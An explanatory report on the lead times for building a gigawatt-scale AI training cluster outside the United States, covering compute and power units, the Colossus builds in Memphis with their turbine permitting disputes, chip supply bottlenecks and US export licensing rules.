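# Lead times for building a new frontier-scale AI cluster outside the United States

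## What a frontier-scale cluster is and how its lead time is counted

An AI data center is a building, or group of neighbouring buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. The largest now hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city, and the five largest are all in the United States. How long a company or government elsewhere would need to build one that size depends on how quickly it can get chips, generate power on site, connect to the grid and construct the halls. Published lead times for such projects range from four months to several years, in large part because people measure different things. This section therefore first defines the units and when the count starts and ends.

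### What the machine consists of

The basic part is the accelerator, a chip that does the repetitive arithmetic of AI very fast. Most large sites use graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia; Google has its own TPU chips and Amazon its Trainium. Builders pack accelerators into racks, tall cabinets in which the chips sit close enough to exchange data quickly. The standard Nvidia rack in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute, and most of the measurements of large sites below are its work.)

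Cables and switches join the racks into a network so that thousands of racks can work on one job. The chips are cooled by liquid because air cannot carry away so much heat from so small a space. The liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release it. Power comes from the grid through a substation, from gas turbines on the site, or from both, with diesel generators in reserve.

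Training is the reason for putting all this in one place. Each chip does part of the work and repeatedly exchanges results with the others, so one slow link can delay the whole run. A single campus keeps the links short, has fewer points of failure and needs only one set of approvals. In 2025, Epoch expected single-site training to remain the norm for another two years. It estimated that the largest run would by then need the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100 chips, given that xAI's Grok 4 had used about 100,000 and training compute was growing fivefold a year.

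Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) suggests that more companies may do so as single sites run short of power. A builder who cannot get a gigawatt of power at one site might therefore link several smaller ones, though developers have so far demonstrated this only below frontier scale.

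### Units of compute and power

Sites use different chips, so a common unit is needed to compare them. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A site's capacity in H100e is its number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, divided by the peak speed of an H100.

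IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which typically add 20 to 50%. When Epoch has no better evidence, it estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the giant cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

The first block of machines at Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is a good worked example because the owner disclosed the numbers. A SpaceX share-offering document, cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch takes to mean the power of the servers.

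- Compute: each processor peaks at about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 2.53 H100e, and 110,000 × 2.53 ≈ 278,000 H100e.
- IT power: switches and other equipment outside the servers add 14%, and 210 × 1.14 ≈ 239 MW.
- Facility power: 239 × 1.4 ≈ 335 MW.

Epoch AI estimates that servers draw about 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside them, so the chips alone account for some 137 MW. The same installation can therefore be described as 137, 210, 239 or 335 MW, depending on what the figure includes.

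Most owners disclose much less, so Epoch's analysts count the fans on cooling units in satellite images, calculate how much heat the units can remove, and derive the IT power from that. They infer the type of chip from what the owner has been buying. They expect 80% of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The H100e measures peak speed but not memory, network quality or idle time, so two sites with the same H100e can differ in how well they train a model.

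### The largest sites in late 2026

At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the five largest sites as follows.

| Site | Chip owner | H100e | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
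| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

A frontier-scale cluster is one with at least a million H100e and roughly a gigawatt of IT power. In Epoch's cost model, such a cluster costs about $38 billion per gigawatt, including $26 billion for servers and network.

The ranking is not stable, since only days earlier Epoch AI had New Carlisle first on power, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Colossus 2 now leads on power by a factor of 1.2, which is within the margin of error, so its lead on compute is much firmer. The power a cluster needs also depends heavily on the choice of chip. New Carlisle gets about 790 H100e from each megawatt, against about 1,180 at Colossus 2, so a builder limited to chips as efficient as New Carlisle's would need almost 1,900 MW to match Colossus 2 on compute.

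The largest site outside the United States in the earlier list was DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, at 473 MW, well under half of the current record. The list may be missing a larger one, since Epoch's database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79%) and most of its sites are American. Epoch's researchers look for the largest sites first and think it unlikely that many bigger ones exist, but they acknowledge that they may have missed a large one abroad.

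### How fast the record moves

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of computing capacity at the largest single site at each date since August 2024, using ten record points. The line shows capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. Because the sample was small and each point had its own error, the researchers refitted the line a thousand times with random changes to the data. The results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months. The trend has held since then. Extended to the end of November, the line gives about 1.45 million H100e, almost exactly the estimate for Colossus 2.

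Growth looks similar over the longer run. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and early 2025. That is within the range of Epoch's refits, so the two results don't prove that growth has sped up.

Power has grown more slowly. In September Epoch AI used the same method on six record events, from 237 MW in August 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, and found that power grew 2.3-fold a year. That is a doubling every ten months, with a 90% interval of eight to thirteen months. The two trends differ mostly because chips do more work per watt each year.

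Epoch also projects which sites will next hold the records for compute and power. The June projections for compute put Google's Goodnight site in Texas at 2 million H100e in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa at 3.5 million that November, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana at 3.7 million at the start of 2028. Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 MW of power in February 2027, followed in 2028 by Hyperion with 1,676 MW in January, New Carlisle with 1,925 MW in March, and Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin with 2,263 MW in May.

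The three power figures for 2028 are about half of what the trend would give. A line through the projected sites alone doubles every 20 months, which Epoch regards as weak evidence of a slowdown. One reason for caution is that the database includes a planned site only once construction has begun, so a cluster started in 2027 and finished within a year cannot yet appear in it. But the sites it does include tend to be delayed. In June, Epoch's data listed the first capacity at Goodnight as arriving that month, and by September the date was mid-December.

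### Where the clock starts and stops

A lead time is the time between two dates, and people choose both differently. The start may be the public announcement, the first order for chips or turbines, the clearing of the land, or the delivery of the first racks. The end may be first operation, a round capacity such as 200 MW, or full capacity. At Stargate Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing began around 31 May 2024 and Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, so the choice between those two starts changes the lead time by about a year. The eight buildings then came into service in stages, and some of those dates are estimates.

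| End point | Months from land clearing | Months from first racks |
|---|---|---|
| First building, 103 MW (September 2025) | 16 | 3 |
| Two buildings, 206 MW (December 2025) | 19 | 6 |
| Four buildings, 412 MW (May 2026) | 24 | 11 |
| All eight, 824 MW (November 2026) | 29 | 16–17 |

The project's lead time can therefore be correctly given as three months or twenty-nine. It also matters whether a gigawatt refers to facility power or IT power. Abilene passed 1 GW of facility power when its last two buildings opened, but its IT power has never reached 1 GW and won't under present plans. Epoch AI points out that announcements of a "gigawatt campus" sometimes refer to facility power, and often to a target for the finished site.

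Epoch AI compared companies' disclosures and found that some call a site operational when it first draws power and others when its computers start work. Outside observers can also be wrong by weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the institute had dated Abilene's third and fourth buildings to 1 April 2026. Epoch moved the date to late May after Oracle wrote on 22 April that 200 MW was running.

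The count also depends on what was already on the site. At Colossus 2, the builders cleared land next to an existing building in February 2025 and had the first machines running by about October, less than eight months later. Abilene's first building, on cleared ground, took twice as long. The many ways of counting help explain why the first Colossus reportedly took 122 days, while GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites that Epoch follows.

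From here on, lead time runs from when a builder with money and a site commits to the project to when the site has a million working H100e, which currently takes roughly a gigawatt of IT power. The date of first operation is recorded separately. Builders seldom publish when they committed, so for actual projects the count usually starts at ground-breaking, which anyone can date from satellite images. This leaves out the months spent on planning, permits and early orders. Most projects outside the United States are also well short of a million H100e, and their lead times mean little without their size.

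### The critical path

A cluster's lead time is the length of its critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps. It is much shorter than the sum of the parts' lead times because much of the work happens at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chips take 12 months to arrive, the halls 14 months to build and the power supply 20 months to install, and that all three start on the same day. Once all three are ready, installing the racks takes 3 months, and commissioning, the testing of power, cooling, network and computers before real use, takes another 2. The project takes 25 months (20 for the power supply, 3 for the racks and 2 for commissioning), although the five figures add up to 51.

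Finishing the halls half a year early would save this builder no time, because they would stand empty until the power came. Halving the time for power, from 20 months to 10, would save only 6 months, because the halls would then be the last to be ready. For the same reason, a fast build shows how quickly one team finished the steps it had to take, but a builder in another country may be waiting for something else.

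By default, Epoch's analysts date first operation to 150 days after the roof is completed, which allows time to fit out the hall. They push the date back if cooling or power is still missing.

Large sites open in stages, and each stage can have its own critical path. Abilene's first two buildings could run on a 200 MW substation dating from 2022. When the first building went into service in September 2025, the 1 GW substation for the wider campus was unfinished and five of the ten gas turbines then on the site were under construction. A builder that already has a modest power supply can therefore reach first operation early and still wait a year or more for full capacity.

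## How Colossus was built in 122 days

The best-known fast build is the first Colossus, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) installed in an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Musk announced on 2 September that 100,000 H100 chips were online, and that the work had taken 122 days "from start to finish". Those chips have a tenth of the computing capacity of a frontier-scale cluster today. The company's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, reached frontier scale, taking about fifteen and a half months from land clearing to pass a million H100e. At both sites, xAI saved time mainly by not waiting for grid power.

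### From empty factory to 100,000 chips

Musk has said that the data center companies xAI first approached quoted 18 to 24 months. Utilities also gave timelines of years, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, Cleanview's inventory of the power supply at both sites. xAI instead took over a vacant Electrolux appliance factory of about 750,000 square feet, on a site served by a 16-inch gas main.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of work to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared in satellite images. Counting back 122 days from Musk's announcement gives 3 May, nine days later. The choice of Memphis became public in June, when work was already under way.

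Electricity was the main obstacle. Musk said the factory had a 15 MW supply, but the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, put the existing substation at 8 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch estimates that 100,000 chips needed 139 MW of IT power, so even 15 MW was only about a tenth of what they needed. In June xAI brought in gas-fired generators on trailers. It also rented mobile cooling units so that it didn't have to wait for a permanent cooling plant.

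The computers came in large, identical pieces. *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build* (Kennedy, 2024) describes racks of 64 GPUs with their own pumps and liquid cooling. Eight racks made a block of 512 GPUs, and crews repeated the block until they had filled four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each. The server maker Supermicro assembles its racks in San Jose, California, before shipping them, according to its chief executive in *Super Micro CEO Charles Liang said he teamed up with Elon Musk’s xAI* (Gerut, 2025). Much of the remaining work was cabling. Each eight-GPU server had nine network links, for a total of more than 110,000 in the cluster, and crews cut every optical fibre to length on site.

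They worked in shifts around the clock. Kennedy, who visited twice, attributes the speed to a "surge of experts" from different suppliers working side by side. The article is good evidence about the equipment but not about what went wrong, since Supermicro sponsored it and Musk's team had to approve the visit.

Nvidia reports that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. That is the time to the first job, when only part of the cluster was in place. According to Epoch, 25,000 chips were running on 11 August, enough to fill one of the four halls.

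Running so many GPUs together put a new strain on the power supply. The GPUs all pause at once to exchange results, so their power draw jumps and drops within milliseconds, and the strain from this made the cluster less reliable. To absorb the swings, xAI put Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of a shipping container, between the supply and the servers.

### How much was running on day 122

Colossus was probably not fully running when it was announced. Two people who knew the chip order and the site's power capacity told reporters in early September that they believed fewer than half of the chips were running, because of shortages of power or network equipment. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk’s new Memphis data center hits an AI milestone*, xAI first had all 100,000 running at the same time in late September, about three weeks after the announcement. Epoch's record shows 100,000 chips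 on 2 September, but that is also the date of Musk's post.

The power figures fit the later date. Experts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Nvidia-powered Colossus supercomputer faces pollution allegations from under‐reported power generators* estimated that running every chip required at least 155 MW. The grid supplied 8 MW, so the generators had to supply at least 147 MW, about the full output of nine of the 16.5 MW turbines that xAI later kept on the site. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power supplier, approved a 150 MW grid supply only in early November, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*.

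The first Colossus therefore seems to have taken about five months from the first visible work to 100,000 chips running together. That is still very fast. Liang says such a data center usually takes a year or longer.

### What the 122 days leave out

The 122-day count starts after xAI had found its building and leaves out the wait for chips, which is long for most buyers. Hetzner reports that xAI had a head start because it took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. xAI also had funding available, having raised $6 billion in May 2024. Epoch puts the capital cost of the first 100,000 chips and their facility at $5.3 billion.

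The largest omission is the permanent power supply.

| Date | Days from first visible work | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 0 | New road at the factory |
| 11 August 2024 | 109 | 25,000 chips running |
| 2 September 2024 | 131 | Musk announces 100,000 chips |
| Late September 2024 | about 150 | All 100,000 run at once |
| 17 February 2025 | 299 | 200,000 chips |
| Early May 2025 | about 375 | New substation brings grid supply to 150 MW |
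| November 2025 to February 2026 | 560–660 | Another substation adds a further 150 MW |

BigDATAwire (2025) reported that the first new substation was connected in May 2025, eight months after Musk's announcement. The next one was due that autumn, but Epoch's analysts still saw construction around it in October. An image from February 2026 showed cables joining it to the building. The full grid supply of 300 MW thus took between 18 and 22 months, about what the data center companies had quoted for the whole project. xAI saved time by finding a way to run the chips before the full supply was connected.

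As a condition of its grid supply, xAI agreed that the utility may cut its power when the grid is under stress, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*.

The second 100,000 chips reportedly took 92 days. Counted from the 2 September announcement, that period would have ended in early December, but Epoch first lists 200,000 chips on 17 February 2025, 168 days after the announcement. That day, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Either the 92 days began some time after the first phase ended, or they ended well before the new chips were in full use.

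xAI had to redo some of the work. In the second half of 2025 it began replacing its air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers, and Epoch estimates that the site's usable capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e for some weeks during the change. The chillers were gone by February 2026.

### The turbines in Memphis

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, and a large group of them normally needs an air permit before installation. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, commissioned a flight over the site and counted 35. They were not necessarily all running, since Tom's Hardware found only eight bright spots in a thermal image of the site and suggested that xAI might be using the turbines in turns.

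After the public complaints, xAI began removing the surplus turbines, and in July 2025 it received a permit for 15 permanent ones. The Law Center appealed, but satellite images from October 2025 still show 12 turbines, with a combined output of about 198 MW, and the same number remained in May 2026.

The dispute in Memphis ended with most of the extra turbines removed and a smaller plant made legal. By then the cluster had been training models for almost a year, and the first new substation had taken over much of the load. The main consequence for the company was local opposition, which affected where it put the turbines for its next site.

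### Colossus 2

For Colossus 2, xAI again started with an existing building, a million-square-foot warehouse built in 2023. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) dates the purchase to 7 March 2025, a week after land clearing began beside the warehouse, and counts 119 chillers on site by 22 August, enough to cool about 200 MW. Some racks had arrived in July. But in September Epoch saw turbines that crews had not yet fully connected, and the first machines started only in October.

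The next stages were built increasingly quickly. The site had 490 MW of IT power by early April 2026 and almost twice that by mid-June, when it also passed a million H100e. Its IT power was above a gigawatt by late November, 21 months after land clearing, which was later than most public forecasts had predicted.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A gigawatt possible within three months | September 2025 | 239 MW of IT power in October, and no more by mid-January |
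| 1.4 million H100e during 2026 | November 2025 | 1,475,000 by late November 2026 |
| A gigawatt already running | January 2026 | Cooling for only about 350 MW at the time |
| A gigawatt by May | January 2026 | 946 MW of IT power, or about 1.3 GW of facility power, by mid-June |

The September forecast comes from Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, which relied on the analysis by Ontiveros and colleagues. Musk made the January announcement, and 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* compared it with the cooling visible in satellite images. Facility power probably passed a gigawatt between early April and mid-June, so his announcement was roughly three to five months early. Epoch made the other two forecasts. Its estimate of 1.4 million H100e, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, was close, and its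 May date was also close if a gigawatt means facility power.

xAI got power sooner than its rental contracts implied. In 2025, Solaris, xAI's main turbine rental company, expected to have 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. By mid-May 2026, xAI had about 1.3 GW of generation in place, including units from other suppliers.

### Power from across the state line

Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but its turbines are a few miles south in Southaven, Mississippi. After the protests in Memphis, the city's chamber of commerce said in May 2025 that the new site would have no turbines. In mid-2025 xAI bought a disused power plant in Southaven from Duke Energy and ran lines across the border to batteries beside the halls. As of May 2026, Colossus 2 had no grid supply.

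Regulation caused less delay in Mississippi. In July 2025 the state's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permit, because they were on trailers and each would stay for less than twelve months. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that there were 18 turbines that summer and 57 by June 2026. WIRED's *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* reports that 19 of them arrived between late March and early May 2026.

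In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in federal court under the Clean Air Act. The complaint, NAACP (2026), concerns 27 turbines that xAI installed without permits between August and December 2025, which could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had already ruled that such turbines need permits before they run, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP.

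xAI argued that it had relied on the state's advice. On 30 October 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI of its position, but held that this did not bind the court and that the turbines do not count as exempt "mobile sources". The case continues. The same court had earlier turned down an attempt by the US Justice Department to end it.

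Fines alone would probably not have deterred xAI. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation for a full year, the total would be about $1.2 billion, slightly less than Anthropic has agreed to pay for one month's use of the two Colossus sites. An order to switch the turbines off would be far more serious. xAI has told the court that its chatbot, Grok, "would largely cease to function" without them, according to Benzinga (2026). The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, lists injunctions and revoked permits as a business risk in the filing.

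The permanent generators are taking longer to install than the computers did. Mississippi approved 41 of them, with a combined output of about 1.2 GW, in March 2026. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed in April, and xAI had installed none by mid-May. DeSoto County News reports that the plant will be finished in early 2027. The first mobile turbines arrived in summer 2025, so a twelve-month limit on them would expire several months before their replacements are ready.

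### What a builder abroad could copy

A developer in any country can buy much of what this method requires, but the hardest parts to reproduce are the chips, the spare turbines and a government willing to let the turbines run early. xAI accounted for 67% of Solaris's order book in 2025, which suggests how much of the turbine rental market one gigawatt site can absorb.

| What xAI had | Could a builder abroad reproduce it? |
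|---|---|
| An empty factory or warehouse | Yes, in most industrial regions, although few buildings are large enough for a gigawatt |
| Chips already delivered to a sister company, then a large allocation from Nvidia | Rarely; most buyers must wait for an allocation, and many also need a US export licence |
| Racks assembled and cooled as standard units | Yes, once the chips are available |
| Dozens of mobile turbines at short notice | Only in part, because rental fleets are small and makers of new turbines have long backlogs |
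| A large gas supply close to the site | Only near a major pipeline or an existing gas plant |
| Permission to run turbines before the full permit process | Where the government backs the project and the courts do not intervene; unlikely under strict air-quality law |
| Batteries to smooth power swings | Yes |
| Specialist crews from many suppliers, working day and night | In part; a country without such an industry has to bring them in |
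| Billions of dollars available at the start | Yes, for state funds and the largest companies |
| An owner who accepts legal risk and pays for temporary equipment as well as permanent | Yes, but lenders and customers may object |

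## Getting the chips: supply, allocation and export licences

xAI started Colossus with chips that Nvidia had already delivered to a sister company, but a new builder abroad has to order its own from a supply chain that is sold out. In many countries, it also needs a US export licence. A cluster of one million H100-equivalents (H100e) needs roughly 400,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. A buyer without a reservation should expect to wait one to two years for that many. Licensing doesn't lengthen the wait in most of Europe. The first Gulf approvals took about six months, and in China even approved chips have not arrived.

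### From silicon wafer to rack

Almost all advanced AI processors start at TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It prints them on wafers, silicon discs 30 cm across, in a process with more than a thousand steps. At the same time, memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. The processors need HBM because ordinary memory can't supply data fast enough to keep them busy.

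TSMC then mounts the processors and memory stacks side by side in one package, using a process called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). Finally, server makers fix the packages to circuit boards, add cooling and network parts, and build and test the racks. At 72 chips to a rack, 400,000 chips fill about 5,600 racks.

The working times below are rough industry figures for an order that never has to queue.

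| Stage | Working time | Supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 3–4 months | TSMC has none to spare |
| HBM | About 6 months | Short, with prices rising steeply |
| CoWoS packaging | 1–2 months | Tight; new equipment takes up to 8 months to arrive |
| Boards, network parts and rack assembly | Several weeks | Optical parts and circuit boards are short |

The processors and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are made in parallel, but the memory takes longer, so it determines when packaging can start. HBM takes six months, packaging one or two, and building the racks about one, for a total of eight or nine months from the first wafer to a finished rack. A customer can get chips sooner only if Nvidia started making them before the order came, or if another buyer gives up its place in the queue.

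### Which part is scarcest

Advanced wafers are probably the tightest constraint on chip supply at the end of 2026. Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, reports that in early December TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers and equipment makers that the company had no extra wafers, and blamed the equipment makers for not delivering enough machines. TSMC has an interest in blaming them, since it decides how many machines to order and how early. But HardverFokusz.hu's *Elfogyott a TSMC szabad gyártási kapacitása* (2026) reports that ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for chip-printing machines, itself said in October that its planned output would fall short of customers' needs in both 2027 and 2028.

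TSMC has broken ground on another phase of its plant in Arizona, but the new phase will take years to build and equip, so it will not help anyone who orders chips now.

Memory is nearly as scarce and may stay scarce for as long. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs three to four times as many wafers as ordinary memory of the same capacity, and memory makers are adding stacking lines slowly. The market researcher TrendForce forecasts that the average HBM price will rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). A GB300 carries 288 gigabytes, or 2,304 gigabits, so the increase would add about $4,700 per chip. A gigawatt cluster with 500,000 chips would cost $2.3 billion more, about a tenth of the cost of its servers and network.

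A Gulf state fund could easily pay that, but it is less certain that the memory will be available to buy. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and does not expect supply to match demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Team Group gains when customers hurry to buy, but its dates are close to ASML's.

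Packaging, the best-known bottleneck of earlier years, is still tight. Chen (2026) reported in July, in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, that shortages of both advanced wafers and CoWoS packaging were holding back Nvidia and its competitors, and that some of the work was moving to other companies. Tom's Hardware reported, in *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by 20% in October and that delivery times for packaging equipment had reached eight months. This figure doesn't measure how long customers wait for chips, but it suggests that packaging capacity can grow faster than wafer capacity, which depends on larger machines and new buildings.

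Buying from another chip designer doesn't avoid the problem. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, also depends on TSMC. It needs more wafers and packaging than it can get, and is short of optical components and circuit boards, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). A shortage of a cheap part can delay a finished rack as much as a shortage of processors can. The main alternative outside this supply chain is Chinese-made chips, which are slower and also scarce.

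### How Nvidia shares out its chips

One cluster is a small part of Nvidia's output. Nvidia reports data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. The servers and network for a gigawatt cluster cost $26 billion, or about three weeks of those sales. Newcomers have difficulty getting chips because other customers have already claimed most of Nvidia's upcoming output.

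Nvidia publishes no formula for dividing its chips among customers, but its incentives are fairly clear. It reserves capacity long before it has chips to sell, so it has good reason to prefer customers who can forecast their orders several quarters ahead and are sure to pay. In October it announced billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts (Uko, 2026, *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*). The extra capacity will become available between 2027 and 2028. By November Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers totalled $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

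In January 2026, Nvidia reportedly asked Chinese buyers of its H200 chip to pay in full in advance, when it was unclear whether the US and Chinese governments would allow the shipments.

Nvidia also wants to know that the chips will be used. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in early 2024 that the company tried not to allocate chips to a customer whose data center wasn't ready. This can hold up a newcomer whose lenders want to see a chip order before they pay for the power plant, because Nvidia may want to see the plant first. xAI avoided this problem in Memphis by renting turbines.

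The large US cloud companies do well on all these tests. They buy every generation of chips, place orders for many sites at once and can send a delivery to another building if the intended one is not ready. A new foreign buyer with a single site can offer none of this and will usually get its chips after them.

Governments that want their own AI systems may have reason to expect better treatment from Nvidia, which has courted them partly because its largest customers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. But Huang, who led that effort and knew several Gulf leaders personally, resigned in November 2026. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, expects Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts but to check more carefully how buyers use the chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

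The experience of Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, suggests that political support does not guarantee quick delivery. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Its next detailed plan, in October 2026, was for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, in phases starting that quarter. Large deployments are due to begin in mid-2027, about 20 months after the first announcement. Licences and unfinished buildings may account for part of the delay, so it does not reliably measure the wait for Nvidia's chips.

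Manufacturing takes at least eight or nine months, and most of the capacity Nvidia is paying for arrives in 2027 and 2028. A well-funded buyer that orders 400,000 chips now could plausibly receive the first racks after about a year and the last after about two. This estimate depends on US companies keeping their own orders.

A foreign project can get chips sooner by letting a US company own or rent the machines, because the US company brings its own chip allocation. Musk's planned 500 MW site with Humain follows this pattern, as does Stargate UAE, the 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is developing with several US partners. The drawback is that the host country may not control what runs in the data center.

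### The rule that never took effect

A chip order may also need permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. US rules cover Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because American technology goes into designing and making them.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* set out a worldwide licensing system with exceptions for trusted buyers. Close allies would have had fairly free access. In most other countries, a company that passed a security review could have bought the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips over two years. A frontier-scale cluster today needs more than three times that number, so the rule would have limited the size of clusters that companies could build in the Gulf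 or South-East Asia.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS went back to requiring licences for fewer countries, namely those in its groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also on one of its lists of favoured partners. D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. D:4 covers countries that raise missile technology concerns, and at the time it included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Companies with headquarters in China or another D:5 country needed a licence wherever they built.

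For the next eighteen months, a buyer in Germany, Malaysia or Brazil with no Chinese parent company could import any number of GB300s without a licence.

### Licences in the Gulf

The Gulf states had to wait for US permission to import chips. The United States and the UAE agreed on a plan for AI cooperation in May 2025. Six months later, on 19 November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to receive up to 35,000 GB300s each. US regulations call for a decision on a licence within 90 days, but that period is paused while officials wait for information or for assurances from another government.

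Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a new worldwide system of chip export controls that set stricter conditions for larger purchases, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 GB300s. A frontier-scale cluster of a million H100-equivalents needs about twice as many GB300s as the upper threshold, so every new one abroad would have faced the strictest conditions. The department withdrew the draft in March.

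The next change was far more generous, though only to one country. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) is the text of a rule that took effect on 10 July. It moved the UAE into a group of favoured partners and let certain buyers there import advanced chips without a licence:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
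- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries and no expiry date.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The law firm briefing *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026) criticises press reports that described the chips as licence-free for the whole country. Other companies can apply to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

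The rule lets approved buyers import chips without the months-long wait for a licence, on two conditions. First, both the company that receives the chips and every end user must be on the list, so G42 still needs a licence to import chips for a tenant that BIS hasn't approved. Second, G42 and Core42 must become US companies by the April date or apply again. Chips that Nvidia starts making for G42 now would be ready well after that date.

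### How long a gigawatt takes under an annual allowance

A limit on the number of chips can matter more than the time it takes to get a licence. Epoch estimates that a 200 MW block in Abu Dhabi holds roughly 100,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 253,000 H100s. A gigawatt cluster would consist of five such blocks and need about 500,000 GB300s.

Suppose the buyer may import 100,000 chips a year. If deliveries are spread evenly, the 500,000 chips for a gigawatt cluster take 5 years to arrive. If the buyer can import each year's allowance on the first day of the year, the fifth and final batch arrives after 4 years. A cluster of a million H100e needs 395,000 chips, which take about 4 years to arrive with even deliveries or 3 years with annual batches.

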